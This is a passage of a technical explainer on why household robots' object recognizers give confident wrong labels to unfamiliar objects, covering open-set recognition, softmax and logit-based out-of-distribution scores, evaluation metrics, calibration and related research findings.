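# Confident misclassification of unfamiliar household objects by robots

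## What a robot's object recognizer does, and how its errors are counted

An object recognizer is the software that names the objects in a robot's camera images. A household robot needs one to find objects to fetch and to plan paths around obstacles. Engineers train the recognizer on photographs in which people have marked and named the objects. It can then output only those names or, in newer systems, names from a list that someone supplies. A home contains many more kinds of objects than any such list. When the camera captures an object that isn't on the list, the recognizer often returns a listed name with a high confidence score.

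Suppose a tidying robot has a recognizer that can label objects only as "cushion", "bag" or "shoe". A cat is asleep on the sofa. The recognizer draws a box around the cat and labels it "cushion", with a confidence of 0.92.

### From camera frame to label

The camera delivers a frame, which is a grid of colour values, often with a distance reading for each point. In one common design a first network proposes candidate boxes, rectangles that may hold an object. For each box the system then computes features, a list of numbers that condenses what the box shows. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, typically has 1,024 of them per box, according to Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning*. A last layer takes weighted sums of the features and produces one raw score per class, the logit. The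 softmax formula turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose the box around the cat gets logits of 6.0 for cushion, 2.5 for bag, 1.0 for shoe and 3.0 for "background", an extra class that stands for "nothing of interest". The exponentials are about 403, 12, 3 and 20, which add up to 438, so cushion gets 403/438, or 0.92. This is the largest value for any class, and it is called the confidence. The formula only divides a total of one among the classes on the list, which doesn't include "cat", but people often read the confidence as the probability that the label is right.

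A detector makes around a thousand predictions per image, most of them useless. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, describe how these are usually filtered. The detector first drops every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold. Many designs then remove duplicate boxes that cover the same object. Engineers usually set the threshold to get the best results on the known classes, so unknown objects don't affect the choice.

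Robots differ in what they do with the label next. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) describes a system that projects labels into a 3D model of the room and flattens the result into a floor map. The map has one layer for each known category, plus one for obstacles and one for explored ground. The cat would be recorded in the cushion layer. If it got no label, it could still appear in the obstacle layer, because the distance readings show that something is there.

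The system in *MoMa-MO* (Song and Bai, 2026) relies more on the object's name. Its robot, a four-legged machine with an arm, may push an obstacle aside instead of walking around it. A detector supplies the obstacle's category, position and size, which the system writes out as text. A large language model uses this text, without seeing the image, to estimate whether the obstacle will move. If the detector labels a cat on the floor "cushion", the language model cannot check the label against the image and may judge that the obstacle can be pushed. The robot observes the result of each push and corrects its record if a box turns out to be too heavy, but the result gives little information about whether the name was right.

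### One picture, or a room full of objects

A classifier gives one answer for a whole picture, which is assumed to show one main object. A detector has a harder job because it must estimate a box and a set of class scores for each of several objects in a scene (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017, *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*). Most candidate boxes in a living room contain carpet, wallpaper or part of a table leg, so the detector needs some way to discard them. Faster R-CNN and many other detectors do this by adding a background class to the N known classes and sorting each box into one of the resulting N + 1 classes.

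*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) explains why a detector may not classify the cat as background. Training can only draw its background examples from the available pictures, while the kinds of objects in the world are endless. When these detectors report a result, they also consider each class score on its own rather than comparing it with the background score, because background often scores higher than the correct class on ordinary known objects. In the example behind the paper's title, a detector with 20 classes, none of them "elephant", labelled an elephant "cow" with a score of 0.96.

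Other detectors have no background class. RetinaNet scores each known class independently, so a box containing a person on a chair can score high for both, and an unknown object should score low for all classes. The YOLO family first computes an "objectness" score, which its designers meant as the probability that the box holds a known object, but Dhamija and colleagues found that many unknown objects also get high objectness scores.

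The standard photo collections contain many unlabelled objects, and Zhou and colleagues point out that ordinary training treats these as background. As a side effect, a detector may have learned to ignore cats on sofas, which is a different error from calling them cushions.

### Closed and open sets

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) observed that almost all tests of recognition systems were "closed set", meaning that every class in testing was already known in training. A recognizer that must answer with one of its known classes has this assumption built in. For a model trained on cats and dogs, the assumption is that no other classes exist, an example from *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026). Scheirer and colleagues distinguished classification from recognition, which people often confuse. Classification is choosing among given classes.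 In recognition, the system can name only a few classes and may meet many more things that it cannot name, so it must be able to refuse to answer instead of always returning the most likely class. Open-set recognition is the task of naming the known objects correctly while rejecting the rest as unknown.

They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

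Target classes are the ones the system should identify. If the robot has three names and the room contains only cushions, bags and shoes, openness is 1 − √(6/6), or zero. In a home with 100 kinds of objects, openness for the same robot is 1 − √(6/103), about 76%. The formula uses only the number of kinds, not how often each appears or how much it looks like a cushion. The gap it describes does exist indoors. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues tested a detector on SceneNet RGB-D, a large set of computer-rendered rooms with 182 kinds of objects. Of these, 100 were not among the 80 classes in COCO, the standard collection of photographs used to train the detector.

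Researchers usually sort classes by what the training contained. Known classes have labelled examples. "Known unknowns" are labelled negatives, such as patches of grass or sky that the training marks as unwanted without dividing them into meaningful kinds. "Unknown unknowns" never appear in training at all. The cat is an unknown unknown if the training photographs contained no cats. If unlabelled cats lay about in them, its status is murkier. (There is a fourth phrase, "unknown knowns", which is best avoided. In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) it means classes with a description but no training pictures, whereas Dhamija and colleagues use it for unfamiliar views of known objects.)

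Open-vocabulary models match images to class names supplied as text. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that these models still make the closed-set assumption, because they choose only from the query set, the list of names they are given. The model picks the name that fits the image best, even when the right name is not on the list. The navigation system in *Room-Mediated Co-occurrence for Zero-Shot Object-Centric Semantic Navigation via Frontier Scoring* (2026) runs an open-vocabulary detector with 1,203 names, but the robot can still meet objects that are not among them.

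### What can go wrong

The detector may miss the cat and leave no box on it. It may find the cat but reject it. Or it may label the cat as a known class, which is an open-set error. An ordinary detector gives the same output in the first two cases, because it discards low-scoring boxes. Full open-set recognition requires a box marked "unknown", which could help a robot avoid dropping a bag on a cat on the sofa.

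The reverse error is to reject a known object. The robot leaves a real cushion on the floor because it fails to recognize it, perhaps from an odd angle. A count of either error means little without the other, since a recognizer that rejected everything would never call a cat a cushion but would also never tidy anything up. A more ordinary mistake is to confuse two known classes, such as calling a bag a shoe, and this is the error that accuracy figures record.

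### Ten objects

To reject anything, a system needs an out-of-distribution (OOD) score and a threshold that separates acceptance from rejection. The simplest score is the confidence itself, where high means familiar. Valdenegro-Toro reverses this, so that high means unfamiliar, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. Here are ten invented results for the tidying robot, in order of confidence.

| Object | Known class? | Label | Confidence |
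|---|---|---|---|
| Cushion | yes | cushion | 0.98 |
| Shoe | yes | shoe | 0.96 |
| Sleeping cat | no | cushion | 0.92 |
| Bag | yes | bag | 0.90 |
| Shoe, from above | yes | shoe | 0.85 |
| Potato ricer | no | shoe | 0.74 |
| Cushion, on its edge | yes | cushion | 0.70 |
| Folded towel | no | cushion | 0.66 |
| Bag, half hidden | yes | bag | 0.55 |
| Toaster | no | bag | 0.40 |

The towel is a near unknown, meaning that it closely resembles a known class, and the toaster is a far unknown, meaning that it does not. The cat resembles a known class in outline but not in meaning, and people who discuss "near" unknowns do not always distinguish these two kinds of resemblance.

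With the threshold at 0.50, the robot accepts all six known objects but also accepts the cat, the ricer and the towel, which are three open-set errors. At 0.80, the cat is the only open-set error, but the robot rejects two known objects, a cushion and a bag. The robot rejects the cat only when the threshold is above 0.92, and it then also rejects four of the six known objects. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues report the number of open-set errors, which they call the absolute open-set error. They count detections, so two accepted boxes on one cat count as two errors.

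AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random known object scores as more familiar than a random unknown one, as *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) explains. For example, six known and four unknown objects make 24 pairs. If the known object has the higher confidence in 17 of them, AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Valdenegro-Toro calls AUROC the most common measure in the field. Its weakness is that a robot has to run with one particular threshold, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in learning agents, stresses.

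FPR95 is the share of unknown objects that the system wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known objects. Here, 95% of the six known objects is 5.7, so the robot has to accept all six, which puts the threshold at 0.55. Three of the four unknown objects also pass, so FPR95 is 75%. Not every source defines FPR95 this way, so the definition is worth checking. *OOD-RL-Bench* sets the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and counts the normal cases that raise a false alarm. By that definition, the same table gives four out of six, or 67%.

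Precision at 95% recall uses the same threshold and is the share of accepted objects that are known and correctly named. Here it is six out of nine, or 67%. This figure depends on how many unknown objects there are. If the home held 40 unknown objects with the same spread of scores, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but the robot would accept 30 of them along with its six known ones, and precision would fall to 17%. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues prefer precision and recall for this reason, and for a cluttered home the argument seems right. However, a precision figure from one test does not apply to a room with a different mix of objects. A related measure, Wilderness Impact, is precision without unknown objects divided by precision with them, minus one, times 100. For the original table, at the same threshold, it is 50.

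These measures don't count objects that the detector misses. If a colander is added to the example and gets no box, it has no score, so AUROC, FPR95 and precision at 95% recall don't change. Montoya and colleagues found that in one standard test set of unknown objects, up to 59% of the images produced no detection and were left out of the figures. They propose a normalized open-set error, which divides the errors by the number of all labelled unknown objects. Adding the colander lowers this error from 75% to 60% (three out of five), even though the robot missed an object. They therefore also report unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the system detects as unknown.

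Accuracy on known classes, the figure usually advertised for recognizers, is six out of six in the table. It stays the same whether the four unknown objects each get a confidence of 0.30, which gives an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of zero, or 0.99, which gives an AUROC of zero and an FPR95 of 100%. The calculation leaves out unknown objects, so no accuracy figure can rule out either case. Only experiments can show whether accurate networks are also good at rejecting unknown objects. Ordinary detection benchmarks are slightly more informative, since a box on an unlabelled object lowers precision. But they count such boxes together with boxes on bare background, and Dhamija and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks overestimate how well detectors do in the real world.

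## Why an unfamiliar object gets a confident label

Recognizers often give unknown objects high confidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of known pictures, scores based on the logits (the classifier's raw outputs) also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unknown ones, a measure called FPR95. Several causes contribute, and some matter much more than others in a case such as a cat on a sofa.

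### Softmax only compares classes

Leaving out the background class for now, suppose the box around the cat gets logits of 6 for cushion, 2 for bag and 1 for shoe. The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5, so cushion gets 97.6%. Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves 1, −3 and −4. The exponentials shrink to 2.718, 0.050 and 0.018, and their sum shrinks to 2.786, so the confidence in cushion is exactly the same, 97.6%, even though the evidence for every class is weaker.

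This happens because adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels:

exp(z_i + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Confidence depends only on the differences between logits. An object that looks slightly like a cushion can get a high confidence if it looks even less like a bag or a shoe. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, point out that confidence can also rise without new evidence for the winning class, because lower scores for the other classes shrink the softmax denominator. For example, if a cat gets a logit of 2 for cushion and 1 each for bag and shoe, the confidence in cushion is 58%. If the bag and shoe logits fall to −3 because the cat has no handles or laces, that confidence rises to 99%, although the cushion logit is still 2.

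Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low probability for every class, so a confidence threshold misses most of them. In their view, such a threshold rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

Most of the confusion between known and unknown objects is already in the logits, before softmax is applied. Softmax adds to the problem by discarding the logits' overall level. The usual training loss is computed from the softmax output, so it doesn't fix that level either. In practice, however, the level carries some information because training starts from small weights and includes a penalty that keeps them small. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) compared softmax confidence with the largest raw logit as out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. The raw logit, which retains this information, did better in all five of their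 tests, but the gain in AUROC was only 0.005 to 0.033. The energy score, a proposed remedy, also uses the information that softmax discards.

Detectors that don't use softmax also have this problem. In an example from Dhamija and colleagues, RetinaNet, which scores each class independently, labeled an object outside its 20 classes "cow" with a score of 0.77. Such a classifier learns a boundary between cows and the other things in its training pictures. It then labels anything on the cow side of that boundary a cow, even if it looks little like the cows in training.

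### Training rewards only what separates the known classes

For a picture of a cushion, the usual training loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to "cushion". A feature is useful to the extent that it lowers this loss. If a soft texture and a rounded outline are enough to tell cushions from bags and shoes, a feature that responds to ears would not lower the loss further, because nothing in the training pictures has ears. The network responds to a sleeping cat's softness and rounded shape, but has no feature for what makes it different from a cushion. It therefore places the cat far from the border between "cushion" and "bag", where confidence would be low, and labels it a cushion with high confidence.

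The loss also reaches zero only when p is 1, so training keeps widening the gap between logits after the label is already right. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers against copying, measured a resulting median confidence above 0.99999 for its classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Such confidence may be reasonable for known objects, which the classifier almost always labels correctly, but an unknown object that produces the same features gets the same wide gap.

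Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. A standard score based on distances between features reached an AUROC of only 0.537 on the dogs, barely better than guessing. The network's training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, which people do easily. Li and colleagues conclude that no score computed afterwards can restore features that the network did not learn.

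*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves a related result for networks that learn from pictures without labels. If a network can do its training task without any information relevant to the labels, its features will contain none, and any detector built on them must fail. The theorem assumes the task and the labels are completely independent, which is rarely true of real photographs, so the paper adds a weaker version for partial dependence and tests it experimentally.

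Most unknown objects match a known class less closely than the cat does. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features responded above a fixed level. Pictures of the known classes activated about ten features, and pictures of the other four activated about six. This supports their hypothesis that networks detect unknown objects mainly by the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all by the presence of new ones.

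Their next experiment used ordinary photographs. The known classes included dogs, dining tables and potted plants, and the unknown ones included cats, sofas and bottles. To find out which features depended on the object, they blurred it and left the rest of the picture sharp. In the pictures of unknown objects with the lowest top logits, the drop came almost entirely from object features that failed to respond. In those with the highest top logits, these features contributed more than they did for an average known object. A cat labelled "cushion" with a confidence of 0.92 probably belongs to this second group. AUROC for the whole test was 0.67.

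The best evidence that features are a cause comes from an experiment that changed them. Dietterich and Guyer chose ten known and ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They trained one network on only the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the 80 remaining classes, then scored both using only the ten known logits. AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886. Both networks were tested on the same pictures with the same scoring rule, so the gain must come from training on more classes. On the same data, replacing confidence with the raw logit had raised AUROC only from 0.726 to 0.757, about a quarter as much.

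The problem is worse when an unfamiliar object closely resembles a training category. Such objects tend to get a familiar name with high confidence, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022) gives the example of a detector with no zebra class that confidently labels a zebra "horse".

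### What the theorem about ReLU networks explains

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of networks must be highly confident about some inputs that are nothing like the training data. These networks use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The family includes convolutional and residual networks, two common designs for image recognition, provided the layer that produces the logits is linear.

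Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, so the logits together are f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row for each class. The theorem assumes that no region's V has two identical rows. Then, for almost every input x, the network's confidence in some class on the scaled input αx approaches 1 as the factor α grows without limit.

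The proof follows a straight line from the origin through x and outwards. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and enter it again. Since the number of regions is finite, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. Let k be the class whose row v_k gives the largest product with x in that region. Its lead over any other class l is

α(v_k − v_l)·x + a_k − a_l

which grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on such differences, so the confidence approaches 1. Two rows can tie for the largest product, but if the rows differ this happens only for a negligible set of inputs, which is why the theorem covers "almost every" x.

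The effect appears in a network with a single input, x. Suppose the cushion logit is 2·ReLU(x − 1), the bag logit is ReLU(x), and the training examples were bags near x = 1 and cushions near x = 4.

| x | Cushion logit | Bag logit | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0 | tie | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | bag | 73% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | cushion | 88% |
| 10 | 18 | 10 | cushion | 99.97% |

Neither line bends again after x = 1, so from x = 2 onwards the cushion line is x − 2 above the other. The confidence is higher at 10, where there were no training examples, than at 4, where the cushions were. Below zero both lines are flat, so the two rows of V are identical and the confidence stays at 50%. The theorem's condition rules out this case, which Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine in a normally trained network unless the output is constant.

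More data of the same kind doesn't change this. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fitted small ReLU networks to the curve x² between −3 and 3. More training points improved the placement of the bends inside that range, but the last straight piece still continued without limit outside it.

However, pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so an image can't be scaled without limit. Hein and colleagues state that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. They also multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers forced the values back into range, 99.9% of the images still got more than 95% confidence from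 both networks. Valid pixel values can therefore produce the effect, but these images showed harsh static rather than household objects.

Ordinary pictures gave less extreme results. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test pictures, 0.764 on CIFAR-100 and 0.738 on classrooms. The CIFAR-100 and classroom figures are too high for pictures that mostly have no correct label, but they are well below the limit in the theorem. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 0.821 on handwritten letters and 0.492 on grey photographs. The photographs are less like digits than the letters are, yet the network was less confident about them, which suggests that distance from the training data was not what raised its confidence.

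Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including the worst variations they could find. The table shows average confidence with ordinary training and with this added training.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Ordinary training | With noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 | classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |
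| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.435 |

The added training worked on noise and helped the house-number network with photographs, which look nothing like house numbers. It did not help a network trained on photographs and tested on other photographs. A household robot is in this last situation, so the theorem probably explains little about the cat.

### What the background class catches and misses

A detector's background class could keep the cat from being labelled a cushion. In the earlier example that included this class, its logit was 3.0 and cushion got 92%. Suppose that training on photographs with many unlabelled cats had raised the background logit for cats to 8. If the logits for cushion and the other classes stayed the same, cushion would get only 12%, and the detector would discard the box. As *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026)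 points out, a detector trained this way finds an unknown object only if it happens to draw a box around it.

A detector learns to treat unlabelled objects in its training photographs as background. It has had no such training on a potato ricer that appears in none of them, so the ricer's background logit depends on whatever features it shares with carpets, walls and unlabelled clutter. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) criticizes earlier tests for mixing unlabelled training objects with new ones, since ignoring the first kind doesn't show that a detector can reject the second.

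The protection can be narrow. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "unseen" things whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Their classifier labeled whole pictures, but a detector's background class works the same way. A household detector would probably reject objects that resemble its background examples and give a known label to objects that resemble its known classes.

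Detectors usually seem to suppress many unknown objects, treating them as background. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) compared the D-DETR detector's confidence scores for known objects, unknown objects and background. By the paper's measure of separation, unknown objects were closer to background (0.126) than to known objects (0.405). The paper's proposed objectness score reversed this, placing unknown objects 0.538 from background and 0.109 from known objects. So there was evidence that the boxes held objects, but the class scores barely reflected it.

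A detector's errors depend on the background examples used to train it. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, created pictures of objects that resembled the known classes without belonging to them, and trained detectors to treat these as background. False detections of unknown objects fell by 91% for a YOLO detector of street scenes. This is strong evidence that the boundary detectors learn between known classes and background is a cause of open-set errors. The drawback for a robot is that it would get no bounding box for the objects rejected this way.

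### Why calibration does not solve the problem

A recognizer is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 should have the correct label. Engineers often calibrate a network by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before softmax. They choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of known objects.

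Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes logits of 6, 2 and 1 to 3, 1 and 0.5, which lowers the classifier's confidence that the cat is a cushion from 97.6% to 82%. Its confidence for a real cushion with the same logits also falls to 82%. Temperature scaling uses only the logits, so it cannot distinguish two objects whose logits are equal. It also does not prevent the extreme case in the ReLU theorem, where the gap between the logits grows without limit. Dividing that gap by a fixed T only makes confidence approach 100% more slowly.

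The deeper difficulty is that the calibration data contain only known objects. The probability that the robot needs has two parts:

P(cushion | image) = P(known | image) × P(cushion | image, known)

Calibration on known objects corrects only the second part. Suppose a perfectly calibrated recognizer gives a confidence of 0.9 to 100 known objects in a home and labels 90 of them correctly. If it also gives 0.9 to 50 unknown objects there, only 90 of the 150 labels are correct, or 60%. The correction needed depends on how many unknown objects the home contains and what they look like, and the calibration set has no information about either. Adding some unknown objects to the set would help with similar ones, as it does for the background class.

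Valdenegro-Toro expects a model with usefully calibrated confidence to be able to answer "I do not know". That is reasonable for a blurred cushion that could be a bag. But uncertainty between known classes is different from evidence of an unknown one, and Li and colleagues found that uncertainty can be a poor guide to whether an image is unknown. Classifiers are uncertain about some ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several known classes, and using uncertainty to separate these photographs from unknown ones gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Striped textures, which belonged to no known class, produced the same levels of uncertainty as known pictures.

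### What remains disputed for photographs of a home

The effect of softmax follows from simple algebra, and recent work also supports the claim that overlap between known and unknown classes causes errors. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) looks for unknown objects by slightly changing the network's parameters and measuring how much the predictions shift. The paper reports that this method can fail when an unknown object closely resembles a known class, and attributes the failure to the overlap itself rather than to how the method measures uncertainty.

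Researchers agree less about extrapolation. *Exactness at Inference* attributes confident, badly wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs to the last linear piece continuing endlessly. This seems too strong for household photographs. The noise experiments of Hein and colleagues are evidence against it, and so are the vision transformers that Li and colleagues tested. Transformers are not piecewise linear, so the theorem doesn't cover them, yet they make the same errors. Extrapolation could still happen inside a network, since the last layer is linear and unusually large features would produce unusually large logits. But Dietterich and Guyer cite two studies in which unknown objects produced smaller feature values overall than known ones.

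It is also unclear how much the surroundings contribute to the cat's 0.92. The box around the curled-up cat includes some of the sofa, and perhaps part of a real cushion. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that known and unknown pictures often have very similar backgrounds, and proposes extra training that weakens the network's response to backgrounds in order to reduce overconfidence. Dietterich and Guyer warn that a familiar object can hide an unfamiliar one in the same picture, and suggest scoring each detected object separately. Detectors already do this, but their boxes still include some background. However, Dietterich and Guyer's blurring experiment traced most of the change in the logits to the object itself. Neither paper tested boxes cut from living-room scenes.

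Finally, unknown objects can be spread across many classes. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art made of geometric and floral patterns, neither of which has an ImageNet class. The classifiers assigned the images to many unrelated classes, and the features were less consistent than for familiar classes. These images are far unknowns, whereas the cat shares specific features with cushions. If household objects follow the same pattern, a classifier may label a potato ricer a "shoe" in one photograph and a "bag" in the next, and a robot could treat the disagreement as a warning. The robot would get no such warning if a cat looked like a cushion from every side, because the labels would agree.

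## First view: the trained network's own output scores are enough

When a recognizer labels a cat "cushion", it has computed a logit for every known class. On average, the logits for unknown objects differ from those for known objects, though the difference may be small for this cat. Supporters of the first view leave the network unchanged, compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score from the logits, and reject objects whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

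The case for using the network's own output scores is largely practical. The recognizer is already on the robot, and the score needs only a little arithmetic on numbers it already produces. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods and timed them on batches of 200 photographs. Simple scores such as the largest logit added almost nothing to the running time or memory use, while some elaborate methods took far longer. The simple scores also leave the labels of known objects unchanged, whereas most methods that retrain the network slightly reduce its accuracy.

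Engineers also do not have to collect pictures of unknown objects, which is convenient because nobody can list everything a home might contain. Zhang and colleagues found that training on such pictures helped mainly when the unknown objects in the test resembled the ones in training.

All this would matter little if the simple scores were much worse than other methods at rejecting unknown objects. How they compare depends on the kind of object and, to a surprising degree, on the network.

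### Five scores

The oldest of the five is the confidence itself, which the research literature calls the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as an OOD score in a paper of 2017, on the reasoning that known objects usually get a higher one:

confidence = max_i p_i

The same two researchers also tried entropy, according to *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes:

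entropy = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

The entropy of the network's output probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when K classes share it equally, so an object with high entropy counts as unfamiliar.

Maximum logit skips softmax and takes the largest raw score, max_i z_i. Hendrycks and other colleagues argued for it in 2022 because softmax confidence is often too high for unknown objects.

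The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines all the logits:

energy score = log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Energy is the negative of this number, but *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) flips the sign so that a high score means familiar, as do the figures below. Liu and colleagues connected the score to probability density, which is roughly how common such inputs are in the training data. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this connection, because its loss doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits. The score therefore works only to the extent that training happens to give known objects higher logits.

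It often does. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the logits of a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The largest logit averaged 9.02 for known pictures, 7.69 for pictures from CIFAR-100 and 5.54 for textures. The other logits moved the opposite way, averaging −0.12, 0.40 and 0.85. Known pictures thus had a higher peak and lower surroundings, and Liang and colleagues built their own score, LogitGap, on this pattern. It is the average lead of the top class over its rivals:

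LogitGap = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ_{j=2..N} (z_(1) − z_(j))

Here z_(1) is the largest logit, z_(2) the second largest, and so on down to the N-th.

The table shows the five scores for three lists of logits. The first two lists are from the cushion example and differ only by a constant of 5. The third is for an object that looks equally like a cushion and a bag.

| Score | 6, 2, 1 | 1, −3, −4 | 6, 6, 1 |
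|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 97.6% | 97.6% | 49.8% |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Maximum logit | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Energy score | 6.02 | 1.02 | 6.70 |
| LogitGap | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Confidence, entropy and LogitGap use only the differences between logits, so they cannot separate the first two lists, but maximum logit and the energy score can. If the second list came from an unknown object, an energy-score threshold between 1.02 and 6.02 would reject it and keep the real cushion.

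The third list shows a drawback of the energy score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares the formulas term by term. The energy score equals the largest logit plus a term that grows as the other logits approach it, and the logarithm of the confidence equals minus that same term. Higher logits for the other classes therefore lower the confidence but raise the energy score. This effect can be large when there are many classes. In a network with 1,000 classes, one logit of 6 with all the others at −5 gives an energy score of 6.02, while 1,000 logits of zero, which favour no class, give 6.91.

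LogitGap is more sensitive than confidence to classes with low logits. If the shoe logit in the first list fell from 1 to −9, LogitGap would rise from 4.5 to 9.5, but confidence would rise only from 97.6% to 98.2%, because the bag's logit would still be the second highest. With hundreds of classes, the lowest logits mostly add noise, so Liang and colleagues keep only the N largest, by default a fifth of the classes when there are many.

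They can also choose N using 100 pictures of known objects. They blend the features of pairs of these pictures, add random noise, and use the results as stand-ins for unknown objects. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this gave N = 88. Using pictures of real unknown objects would have given an N of 90 to 110, with almost the same error rates.

Liang and colleagues also offer a theorem that LogitGap accepts no more unknown objects than softmax confidence does, provided that the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. Ordinary softmax confidence uses a temperature of 1, but with 1,000 classes the theorem requires one above 1,998. At such a high temperature, softmax is nearly flat and ranks objects in almost the same order as LogitGap computed over all the classes, so the theorem has little bearing on normal use.

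The motivating example for LogitGap does little to support it either. It compares two lists of logits, roughly (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), which both get a confidence of 70% although the second has higher logits. But LogitGap is also 1.54 for both lists, while maximum logit would distinguish them, so the case for LogitGap has to rest on experiments.

### Setting a threshold from known objects alone

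To set the threshold, engineers photograph objects of known types that weren't used in training, and sort the photographs by the network's score. If they want the robot to accept 95% of known objects, they put the threshold at the 5th percentile. With 200 photographs of cushions, bags and shoes, the threshold falls between the tenth and eleventh lowest scores. For a detector, they score its boxes instead of whole photographs, because the robot will have to judge boxes.

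Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds this way in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, using 48,365 pictures of known classes. A household robot would have far fewer. With 200 pictures, chance alone could easily put the share of known objects that the robot later accepts three percentage points above or below the intended 95%.

The resulting threshold can be low. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports a threshold of 38% confidence for two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, when each is set to accept 95% of pictures from known classes. A sleeping cat classified with 92% confidence would be accepted.

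Engineers don't have to choose 95%. For a robot that handles fragile things, they could set the threshold to accept only 80% of known objects, and they would know in advance roughly how many cushions it would leave on the floor. As with calibration, they couldn't use the photographs of known objects to work out how many unknown objects would still be accepted. The 95% figure also holds only if the photographs resemble what the robot will see. A threshold set in a bright laboratory may reject far more than 5% of the cushions in a dim living room.

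Choosing among the five scores is harder without examples of unknown objects. *Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* compared three of them on three networks. Confidence had the lowest FPR95 on a ResNet-50d, energy on a MobileNetV3, and maximum logit on a Swin Transformer. An engineer with only photographs of known objects cannot tell from the scores which one will reject the most unknown objects.

### Results on near and far unknowns

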